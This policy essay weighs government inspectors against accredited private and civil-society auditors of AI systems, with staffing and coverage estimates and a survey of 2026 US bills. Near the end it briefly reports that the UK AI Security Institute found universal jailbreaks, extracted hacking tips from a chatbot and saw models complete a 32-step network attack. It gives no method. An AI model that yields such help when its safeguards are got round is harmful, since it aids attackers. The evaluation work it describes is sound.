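# Who Should Audit AI Systems: The Limits of Government Inspection and the Case for Private and Civil-Society Auditors

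## What an AI audit is, and the argument for more kinds of auditors

An AI audit checks how an AI system, or the organisation behind it, performs against stated expectations, standards or claims. For example, if the maker of a hiring tool claims that the tool scores men and women alike, an auditor tests whether it does. Legislators have turned to audits to hold the makers and users of AI to account, much as they rely on audits of company finances. Consulting firms such as KPMG and Deloitte now sell AI audits. People disagree about who should do the auditing. The candidates include the company itself, firms it hires, government inspectors, university researchers, campaign groups, law firms and journalists.

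*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made an influential case for allowing more kinds of AI auditors. It proposed that auditors should be accredited, preferably through a professional organisation, and that public-interest groups, law firms and journalists should be able to qualify alongside academics. The argument depends on some distinctions that are lost when people use the word "audit" loosely.

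### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In AI, an in-house ethics team often does this. Researchers on such a team at Google wrote critiques of large language models, the text-producing systems the company was then developing. Raji and colleagues report that Google blocked the critiques and dismissed some of the researchers. The case illustrates the weakness of first-party audits, which is that the auditor's employer decides which findings are released.

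In a second-party audit, someone who has a contract with the company does the checking or hires an agent to do it. For example, a police department buying facial recognition software might first have a laboratory test it for racial bias. Some American proposals to regulate facial recognition would have required such checks.

A third-party auditor is a public or private body that is presented as independent of both sides and engaged specifically for the audit, usually with standards set in advance. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts as one when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale.

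An outside investigation is a test or inquiry by people who have no contract with the company and usually no permission from it. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photo of their face, and found that accuracy varied with sex and skin colour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had regularly tested face recognition products for years, but did not measure such differences until 2019, when it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues point out that investigations by campaigners, journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits, although they go on to call *Gender Shades* one.

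"Third-party" is the least consistently used of these terms. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from the university's AI institute about an earlier version of Raji's ideas, applies it only to auditors with no contractual relationship to the company, which includes journalists but excludes hired consultancies. The 2022 definitions include hired consultancies. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled its scope and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. The 2022 paper mentions this audit once when discussing conflicts of interest in first- and second-party work, and again as an example of the problems with contracted third parties. Sources also disagree on how to classify Facebook's review of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Raji and colleagues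 call it a third-party audit because Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation to carry it out, while the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* treats it as a case of a firm auditing itself.

So knowing that a system has had a "third-party audit" helps little without knowing who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor could see. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of people working in the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warn that claims of an audit are hard to verify, whoever is supposed to have done it.

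An assessment is usually weaker than an audit. According to the German Marshall Fund, an assessment compares a firm with its own goals, while an audit compares it with standards that somebody else has set. The Fund cites the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain outside assessments. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts ruled against the company, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. An algorithmic impact assessment, which several bills would require, is a more open-ended inquiry into how a system may affect people, and the company's own staff normally write it.

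### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

Accreditation is recognition by a professional or standards body that an auditor is competent and follows set rules. An auditor without it can still do the work, unless another rule reserves that work for accredited auditors. A licence is stricter, since the state forbids anyone to practise without one. Registration means only that an auditor's name is on an official list, which may require an examination or just a completed form. Certification of an auditor is formal recognition that a person or body is qualified. In practice it overlaps heavily with accreditation, and Raji and colleagues recommend "accreditation" in one paragraph and "certification" in the next without distinguishing them.

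They distinguish accreditation from licensing because non-governmental bodies typically accredit, while governments license. In food safety, however, the FDA, a government agency, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

In the same example, one reason for the FDA to act is that the auditor certified a supplier whose food later made people ill. The auditor holds the accreditation, and the supplier holds the certificate. "Certification" very often refers, as it does here, to the approval of a product or business, such as a farm's organic certification. A certificate for an AI system is therefore no evidence that the person who checked the system had any recognised qualification.

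### Five features of an audit scheme

Because the labels are so loose, Raji and colleagues compare audit schemes by their design. They look at five features:

- Scope: how a system comes to be selected for audit (because every system must have one, because of a complaint, or because it seems risky) and what the auditor is to look for.
- Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate between clients.
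- Privileges: what confidential material the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
- Professional standards: rules on method, conduct and qualifications, including accreditation.
- Action after the audit: whether anyone has to publish the findings or do something about them.

The paper applied this scheme to thirteen existing kinds of audit, from the quality of confectionery supplies to nursing homes, and classed ten as third-party. Public officials carried out four of those ten. In the other six, the company under audit chose and paid a private auditor. All six required accreditation. Only two, the audits of company accounts and of greenhouse gas reports in California, made auditors rotate. All thirteen gave auditors some route to information that outsiders could not get, which people who investigate AI systems often lack.

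Accreditation thus appears in exactly the schemes where the auditor has most reason to please the client. That is a good reason to want it there, but it does not show that accreditation solves the problem. According to the paper, an audit labelled third-party "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

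### The proposals that the paper answered

Most policy proposals of the time relied on companies to audit themselves. Raji and colleagues included among these the European Union's data protection regulation, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act in the US Congress, and several state and city measures, such as New York City's requirement of bias audits for hiring tools. These rules tended to specify what an audit must contain and to leave the work to insiders. Raji and colleagues objected that insiders have a conflict of interest and that they tend to look for whatever worries regulators and customers, who are often not the people a system affects. A company that sells predictive software to the police will attend to what the police want from it, while residents of the neighbourhoods that officers patrol may have different concerns.

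Some proposals gave people outside the company a role in oversight, but only regulators or academic researchers. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act and a 2021 bill on online platforms placed duties on companies and left enforcement to the FTC. The 2022 bill would also have given the agency 75 new posts, which the authors read as an admission that it had too few people. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth had suggested that regulators do the auditing. The law professor Nathaniel Persily argued for giving scholars access to company data in the United States. The EU's then-proposed Digital Services Act reserved outside access for academic researchers, as the authors read it.

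The paper argues against relying exclusively on any of these. Raji's 2021 proposal gave the FTC a large role because the agency already has legal powers to obtain information from companies and could share that access with qualified auditors. According to Stanford HAI, the plan also included a national incident-reporting system, to show where audits were most needed, and an independent board to certify auditors and set their standards.

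### The argument in five premises

The case for accrediting a wider range of auditors comes in the paper's discussion of professional standards. It starts from the observation that nobody has settled what a good AI audit involves or who is qualified to do one, and from research in other fields suggesting that training and common standards improve audits. The rest of the reasoning is compact:

1. Demand for AI audits will probably grow a great deal in the near future.
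2. Licensing an occupation reduces the supply of its services, so a licence for AI auditors would make them scarcer just as demand rises.
3. Government agencies lack the scale, expertise and agility to run a fully public inspection system in the near term.
4. Accreditation does not shut regulators out, because a public body can still supervise the auditors.
5. Academic researchers may favour questions that are novel enough to publish over those that affected communities need answered, and other groups can use a broader range of methods.

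The paper concludes that accreditation through a professional organisation may be preferable to licensing, and that recognition should extend to "public interest groups, law firms, and journalists" as well as academics.

The authors give the weakness of government agencies as a reason to prefer accreditation to licensing, but it is a reason to prefer private auditors to public inspectors. A state can license private auditors without inspecting a single AI system, just as it licenses doctors without treating patients. A shortage of inspectors is also not enough reason to include journalists and campaign groups as auditors, because large accounting firms could fill the gap too. The argument for including them depends on the claim about whose questions get asked. If academics and commercial auditors both overlook harms that matter to particular communities, adding more of either will not help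 much.

The point about supply could also count against accreditation. Raji and colleagues want auditors to be vetted and then given access to company systems through controlled channels. If only accredited auditors pass the vetting, a campaign group that fails to get accreditation could still investigate, but it would lack the access needed for a thorough audit. Accreditation would then restrict that group almost as much as a licence requirement would.

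The paper cites accounting as evidence that accreditation and public supervision can coexist. After the energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion and collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and the profession kept writing its own auditing standards. The example does show professional rules operating alongside public oversight, but it is less helpful for choosing between accreditation and licensing, since American states also license accountants.

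### Where the claim about government capacity comes from

The paper cites a single source for the premise about agencies' scale, expertise and agility, *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* by Engstrom and Ho (2020). That article draws on a larger study, *Government by Algorithm* (2020), which Engstrom and Ho wrote with Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Ho is an author of all three works. The study was commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies operate. ACUS (2020) describes the study's subject as how agencies acquire AI systems and oversee their use.

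Engstrom and colleagues searched public sources between January and August 2019 for AI use at 142 of the largest federal agencies, excluding the military and intelligence services. They found that 64 agencies, or 45%, had planned, piloted or adopted AI, in 157 separate uses. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the uses. Computer scientists on the team had too little documentation to judge the sophistication of 61% of the uses. They rated 12% of all uses as highly sophisticated, which is 31% of those they could judge. The researchers advise caution about these ratings. They also reported that the Social Security Administration kept its data in roughly 200 separate databases, and that most of the supporting software was written in COBOL, an outdated programming language.

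These findings concern the government's own use of AI. The study explicitly excludes how regulators monitor private firms that use the technology, such as high-frequency traders or makers of self-driving vehicles, so it doesn't show whether an agency can inspect a company's AI. An agency with antiquated systems and few specialists may well struggle to examine an advanced model, but that is an inference from evidence that dates from 2019. Agency staff had, however, built 53% of the uses themselves, so at least some agencies employed people who understood the technology.

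The article that the 2022 paper actually cites is no more relevant. Engstrom and Ho ask how courts and the public can hold agencies to account for the algorithms they use. They consider an oversight board, but worry that it would take up staff time and spread scarce AI skills more thinly. They also describe a case from Arkansas, where a lawyer for people with disabilities obtained a 21-page printout of the algorithm that allocated their hours of care. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm, but only because officials had failed to give notice of the change. This is good evidence that public institutions find algorithms hard to scrutinise, but it gives little indication of how many AI products a federal inspectorate could examine in a year.

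*Government by Algorithm* contains an argument that counts against handing audits to outsiders. It says contracting works well for goods whose quality is easy to measure, such as police cars, but badly for tasks that call for judgment and are hard to monitor, such as policing, because contractors can do poor work unnoticed. Auditing an AI system seems closer to policing. The argument was about how agencies should obtain AI tools, however, and *Government by Algorithm* also encourages agencies to work with universities and non-profit groups. Still, anyone who relies on private auditors needs to answer this worry, and the 2022 paper's answer is accreditation with public supervision.

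Raji and colleagues have more direct evidence. They report that the FDA, when it assessed medical devices with AI in them, largely deferred to the manufacturers' benchmarks, which rested on limited data from past cases. NIST's late discovery of racial disparities in face recognition, which they also count as a failure of capacity, better supports the claim that different auditors ask different questions. NIST already had a testing programme and the staff to run it, but had not thought to measure the disparities, or had not chosen to.

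### Limits, and the premises that need testing

Raji and colleagues focus mainly on the United States and describe their evidence as selective and incomplete, since it comes from fields as different as vehicle emissions and restaurant hygiene. They do not want to abolish internal audits. They examined each design feature separately, but concede that the features may work only in combination. Access, for example, may matter little if the auditor is not independent. They deliberately take no position on whether legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation should bring about the reforms. This omission matters a good deal for accreditation, which could be a voluntary credential or a condition of legal access to company systems.

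A preprint of the paper also raises the concern that mixing public inspections with private audits might skew the evidence. It responds that both look for the same problems, such as defective products. That may be so, but private auditors, unlike public inspectors, may depend on the business they inspect for their next contract.

Of the five premises, growing demand is the least contentious, since legislatures can create it by requiring audits. Whether accreditation is compatible with public supervision depends largely on how the law is written. The other three premises need testing. The one about government combines three claims, that inspectors are too few, know too little and work too slowly. An agency might have only one of these problems, and private auditors might be just as slow or as short of experts. The premise about licensing depends on whether the loss of supply outweighs any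 gain in quality, and whether accreditation would do better on both. The claim about academics needs evidence that public-interest groups, law firms and journalists find harms that university researchers miss, and that their methods are sound enough for others to rely on the results.

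## How many AI systems government inspectors can reach

Whether a government has too few inspectors depends on how long an inspection takes and how many systems need one. A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, while employers and lenders may use thousands of different tools to screen applicants. An agency with enough staff to inspect every frontier model might still inspect only a tiny share of the screening tools.

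### The steps of an inspection

Before an agency can check whether a tool that ranks job applications treats men and women alike, it must learn that the tool exists. Applicants see only a web form, and the employer may have no duty to disclose that software ranks the answers, unless a law such as New York City's requires notice. Frontier developers usually announce new models, but they can use a model internally without announcing it.

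Inspectors then choose this tool from those they could examine and ask the company for records, such as test results, a list of past versions and the names of customers. They also need a way to run the tool. The company's lawyers may argue that the request is too broad or that the material is confidential, so a step that takes a few weeks of staff time can last for months.

How many AI systems inspectors can reach depends heavily on their agency's legal powers. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, to work out what share of advanced AI audits governments should conduct themselves. They found that public bodies could demand information at any time in aviation, medical devices and nuclear plant cybersecurity, but in power grid cybersecurity they could do so only if they suspected a problem.

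To test a hiring tool, inspectors might submit applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. Testing a frontier model is more open-ended. Inspectors may spend weeks trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, and if they fail, it might only be because they didn't try the right approach. They also have to keep their test questions secret, since a developer could train the next model on them.

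Inspectors then compare the results with the legal standard, write up a finding and give the company a chance to respond. If they find a violation, the agency may negotiate a settlement, issue an order or go to court, and later check that the company has fixed the problem. An agency without those powers may be able to do little more than publish its findings, and even publication can be uncertain. A June 2026 letter from the office of Sen. Budd (2026) cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced AI, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

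The table gives illustrative staff time for each step. A staff-day is one person working for one day.

| Step | Hiring tool (staff-days) | Frontier model (staff-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the system exists | 2 | 1 |
| Choosing it | 3 | 4 |
| Getting records and access | 20 | 75 |
| Testing | 40 | 960 |
| Reaching a finding | 20 | 100 |
| Enforcing, averaged over all audits | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 1,200 |

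Only the figure for testing a frontier model has any basis in research. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If twelve people spent 20 days on each of four threats, the work would take 960 staff-days. The enforcement figures are low because many audits would end without any action, but one contested court case could take far longer.

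### The coverage formula

Two lines of arithmetic turn these figures into an estimate of an agency's reach:

audits per year = inspectors × working days per year ÷ staff-days per audit

coverage = audits per year ÷ systems in scope

The following numbers are illustrative assumptions. Each inspector has 200 working days a year after leave and training. Five frontier developers each release four models a year, 20 in total, and 5,000 hiring and lending tools are in use. Each row below shows what the agency could do if it spent the whole year on one kind of system.

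| Inspectors | Frontier audits per year | Coverage of 20 models | Tool audits per year | Coverage of 5,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.7 | 33% | 80 | 1.6% |
| 75 | 12.5 | 63% | 150 | 3% |
| 400 | 66.7 | All, with capacity to spare | 800 | 16% |

In this example, a frontier audit takes twelve times as long as an audit of a hiring tool, but the share of frontier models an agency can audit each year is about twenty times higher because there are so few of them. To audit every system annually, the agency would need 120 inspectors for the 20 frontier models and 2,500 for the hiring tools. With 40 inspectors, it would take more than 62 years to audit every hiring tool once.

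The result also depends on what counts as a system. If the law required an annual audit of only each developer's most capable model, 40 inspectors could cover all five models in scope. If it required a new audit after every update, even 400 inspectors might be too few. For hiring tools, the agency would have to decide whether to count products or their uses. Two hundred employers might buy the same product and set different cut-off scores, so it rejects more women at one company than at another. Auditing the product once would save a lot of work but could miss these differences.

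The formula assumes that any inspector can do any step, but an engineer can't usually draft a legal order, and a lawyer can't usually test a model. Suppose 30 of the 40 staff are testers and the other ten do everything else. The testers could handle 150 hiring tools a year, but the other ten could process only 33, because the remaining steps take 60 staff-days per tool. Tested cases would pile up waiting for a finding, and the agency would complete 33 audits instead of 80. For frontier models, testing would be the bottleneck, since the testers could handle about six a year and the other ten about eight. Adding testers would therefore help the agency audit more frontier models but not more hiring tools.

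### What agencies have

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has a small budget, though published figures differ. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. The office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave the same figure for CAISI's operating budget.

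If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads and the whole budget went on staff, $10 million would pay for 40 people and $15 million for 60. Fewer would be available for inspections, because CAISI also needs computing power and the Institute for Progress lists several other tasks it must perform, including writing standards and monitoring AI developments. However, CAISI has few developers to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five.

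The UK AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same companies' models, has roughly ten times CAISI's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. That would put the British budget at $100 million or more. The Federation considers CAISI's evaluations rigorous despite the underfunding. A small agency can evidently do good audits, but this doesn't show how many it can do.

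The EU's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. It had about 125 staff in 2025, some of whom worked on research funding and innovation policy. If all 125 inspected models, they could do about 20 frontier audits a year, based on the illustrative figures above. Member states' authorities have the harder task under the EU's AI Act, because they supervise most of the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Each country designates its own authorities, often existing regulators with other duties, so an EU-wide staff total would be a poor guide to coverage in any one country.

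The FTC had about 1,300 staff in 2024 for all its work on consumer protection and competition. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which Congress did not pass, would have added 75 posts, an increase of about 6%. If all 75 people had become full-time inspectors, they could have audited 150 of the 5,000 hypothetical tools each year, or 3%. The FTC would still have had to choose a small number of companies to investigate.

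The FDA, by contrast, must generally review a medical device that poses more than a low risk before a company can sell it. Between the 1990s and January 2025, it authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI in them. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 FDA staff work on auditing medical devices, most of which contain no AI. The companies run most of the tests and submit the results, which greatly reduces the staff-days the agency spends on each device.

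High coverage can hide a shortage of staff. When the law requires a review of every product, an overstretched agency can't skip any, but it can take longer or check less. The FDA's reliance on manufacturers' benchmarks, which Raji and colleagues criticised, may be an example. The coverage formula counts a check of the company's paperwork the same as a fresh test of its product, although the test would be much more likely to reveal a problem the company had missed or concealed.

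Stein and colleagues estimated how many public auditors advanced AI would need by taking the number in each of several industries and scaling it to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The estimate was 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, which employed only 40 public auditors. It was fewer than 30 based on telecommunications equipment, where private auditors do most of the auditing. They concluded that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditors.

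That conclusion depends heavily on which industry AI most resembles. Scaling by revenue is also crude, as they acknowledge. If a developer doubled its sales without releasing more models, the estimate would rise even though there were no additional models to test. Still, 120 inspectors, the illustrative number needed to cover every frontier model, is at the low end of their range.

### How agencies choose what to inspect

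An agency that can't inspect everything has to choose what to inspect based on risk, complaints or chance. Raji and colleagues found that limited capacity seemed to make public inspections more likely to start from a complaint or a rough judgment of risk than from a rule requiring everyone to be inspected.

Choosing audit targets by risk can make a small number of audits much more productive. According to Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, the Securities and Exchange Commission already uses machine learning to pick out suspicious company filings, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automated selection of facilities to inspect.

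Suppose that 5% of the 5,000 tools, or 250, discriminate unlawfully, and that screening software flags 200 of these along with 475 lawful ones. An agency that audits 80 of the flagged tools would expect to find about 24 violations, compared with four if it had picked 80 tools at random. It would still have audited only 1.6% of all the tools and left 595 flagged ones unexamined.

The screening only catches problems someone has thought to look for. Karanicolas warns that risk-based regulation handles predictable, measurable harms better than unexpected ones, and that it is less effective against harms to individuals. Karanicolas was writing about how agencies govern their own use of AI, but the warning applies equally to choosing which companies to inspect. A screening program built on past discrimination cases might check for bias by sex and race but miss a tool that marks down applicants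 with a speech impairment.

Complaints can reveal such problems, but only if the people affected know that something has gone wrong. A person turned down for a job rarely learns whether software made the decision, let alone how it scored other applicants. Complaining also takes time, trust in the authorities and often a good command of the official language. People who fear losing a job or a visa may not complain at all.

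The number of complaints can therefore be a poor guide to where the harm is. Suppose that two tools each wrongly reject 1,000 people. One screens applicants for finance jobs, and 2% of those it wrongly rejects complain. The other screens applicants for warehouse jobs, and only 0.5% complain. The agency would receive 20 complaints about the first tool and five about the second, and might well conclude that the first was four times as harmful. If it then used its complaint records to train screening software, the software would learn the same mistake.

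Random selection doesn't depend on who complains or on what inspectors expect to find. If 5% of tools discriminate, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. A random sample also lets the agency estimate how common violations are, which it can't do from complaints. But those 60 audits would take an agency with 40 inspectors three-quarters of the year, and most would find nothing wrong. An agency might reasonably choose most of its targets based on risk and complaints, and a smaller number at random.

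Low coverage also weakens deterrence. If a company has a 1.6% chance of being inspected each year and saves $100,000 a year by not fixing a faulty tool, the fine would have to exceed $6.25 million for the expected cost to outweigh the saving, even if inspections always uncovered the fault. Few agencies could fine a small software company that much for a first offence, so more inspections may be the only practical way to make the threat credible.

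### Bigger budgets and better software

A shortage of inspectors is partly a political choice, since Congress could fund more of them. H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill to give CAISI a basis in law, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, thinks the agency will need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. At $250,000 per person, $100 million would pay for 400 staff, more than three times the 120 inspectors needed to audit all 20 frontier models in the example.

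On numbers alone, the argument that government can't inspect enough frontier AI systems is therefore weak. The 120 inspectors would cost about $30 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five developers to assess, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry to do it. It adds that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new releases.

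Auditing all 5,000 hiring and lending tools every year would take 2,500 inspectors and cost $625 million, well above the FTC's entire 2024 budget of about $425 million. Auditing each tool once every five years would cost $125 million. That is a feasible sum for the federal government, but a tool can change a great deal in five years. Stein and colleagues also conclude that governments would need help from private auditors when the volume of audits is high. They suggest paying for public and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, and keeping a pool of accredited experts whom an agency could call on when demand rises.

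Software that tests other software could also let an agency audit more systems, but it would help more with frontier models than with hiring tools. If it reduced the testing of a hiring tool from 40 staff-days to four, the whole audit would still take 64. An agency with 40 inspectors could then complete 125 audits a year instead of 80, which would raise coverage from 1.6% to 2.5%. Even if testing took no staff time, coverage would rise only to 2.7%, because inspectors would still have to obtain records, reach findings and enforce them. To raise coverage further, a law would have to shorten those steps too, for example by requiring companies to register their tools and submit data in a standard format.

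A tenfold reduction in the time it takes to test a frontier model would cut the whole audit from 1,200 staff-days to 336. The same 40 inspectors could then audit about 24 models a year, more than the 20 in scope. This assumes that reliable tests exist to automate. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that they don't yet, and gives this as the reason to license private verifiers instead of simply funding CAISI to do the testing. If that's right, the main obstacle to auditing frontier models is a lack of reliable testing methods, which more inspectors or faster software wouldn't directly fix.

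### The federal bills of 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ most in how much of the testing public employees would do.

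The SAFE AI Act would build the most public capacity. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November that also included incident reporting and civil penalties, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the only bipartisan one of the three.

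Placing evaluators inside companies could save much of the time inspectors usually spend learning about systems and negotiating access. Placing fifteen at each of five companies would take 75 people and cost about $19 million a year on the assumptions above. That is more than CAISI's current budget but less than the $20 million in H.R. 9363. The timetable is the larger difficulty. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If five developers each kept releasing four models a year, they would release 30 in that time.

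Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates to check AI systems, would do the testing. Like the FDA's review of medical devices, such a rule guarantees that every model in scope gets some kind of check, so a shortage of staff would delay releases or make reviews shallow.

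The FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that became a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the version introduced in July, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the IVOs, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Developers that broke the transparency and incident-reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

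The government would still have a lot to do if private bodies ran the tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lists the Under Secretary's duties in the July bill, which include setting minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, writing rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest, deciding which IVOs get a licence and reviewing reports of safety incidents. The rules would be due within 180 days of the bill's passage. The earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the standard federal salary scale allows. The July bill gave the new office no funding or special hiring powers and very limited power to charge fees.

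Reading the IVOs' reports would probably take much less effort than writing the rules, vetting the first applicants and checking whether an IVO's tests were any good. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner explains that, under the earlier draft, IVOs would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year. With five developers and one IVO for each, that would mean about ten regular reports a year. The office would have to do most of the other work before the first report arrived.

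The executive branch is also turning to private auditors without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

All three bills cover frontier models, and a few hundred public employees could plausibly inspect all of those. The bills would do little to get ordinary hiring and lending tools inspected. The case for outside auditors is stronger for those tools because the shortage of inspectors is much worse.

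## Expertise and speed in public and private hands

An agency with plenty of inspectors could still do poor audits if they lacked the right skills. Even a good audit would be of little use if the company replaced the product before the inspectors finished. Raji and colleagues suspected government of both weaknesses in 2022, and many people still do. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), most people working on independent verification organisations in the United States assume that bureaucracy would make government testing too slow and politics would make it hard to staff. Even if those assumptions are right, private auditors are a better choice only if they know more or work faster.

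### The skills an audit needs

An audit of a hiring tool draws on at least five kinds of knowledge. A machine learning engineer runs the tool and works out what data it was trained on. A statistician decides how many test applications to submit, and whether a gap between men's and women's scores could be due to chance. A security specialist checks whether an outsider could read or alter the scores. A lawyer knows how large a gap is legal. A recruiter knows that a year's break in a CV often means a new baby, so a tool that lowers scores for such breaks may put mothers at a disadvantage.

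Auditing a frontier model requires a similar mix of expertise, but the field knowledge needed depends on the threat. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, but probably not whether its plan for breaking into a bank's network would.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should mirror the development team role for role. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that any role without a counterpart can't be audited. Matching every role seems too demanding for a narrow audit, since testing a hiring tool for sex bias doesn't require an expert in web design. Under his standard, auditors doing a broad audit of a frontier developer would have to recruit from almost every specialism the company employs.

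Governments need some of this expertise even if private firms do the testing, because officials who can't judge a test will struggle to tell whether an auditor is careful. Stein and colleagues estimate that specialists make up 70–90% of the staff who audit medical devices at the FDA. The share is 20–40% for telecommunications equipment, which private laboratories test, but 70–90% in the small federal team that oversees company accounting, even though private firms do those audits.

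### Pay, hiring and departures in government

The main US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Stein and colleagues found average salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep learning engineers in 2024, so an agency could pay an ordinary engineer the market rate, but only near the top of its scale. Frontier specialists cost far more. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, offers up to $503,000 a year, according to a Business Insider story summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Low pay is therefore a greater obstacle to public audits of frontier models than to public audits of hiring tools.

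Hiring rules can also be an obstacle. The British civil service must normally recruit on merit through open competition. Its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, allows temporary exceptions, some of them because the service "simply struggles to recruit" in a field. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as the example.

Governments can also lose experts quickly. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the former US Digital Service, which the Trump administration had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency. Days later the administration closed 18F, another team of government software specialists. Neither team inspected companies, but both were among the few places in the federal government where a skilled engineer could expect to work with other skilled engineers. Private auditors lose staff too, but a new administration can't close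 all of them at once.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The strongest evidence that a state can build expertise comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023. The institute wanted to hire some of "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields", and in 2024 it raised the difficulty of recruiting them with the regulator, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

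The AI Security Institute now reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute did this without matching private salaries. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay. The institute pays more for a few posts. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offers at least £230,000,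 while its *Director AISI* advertisement offers no more than £162,500, so the head of research could earn more than the person running the organisation.

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need.

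The institute also builds Inspect, which is free evaluation software. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, run their tests on it.

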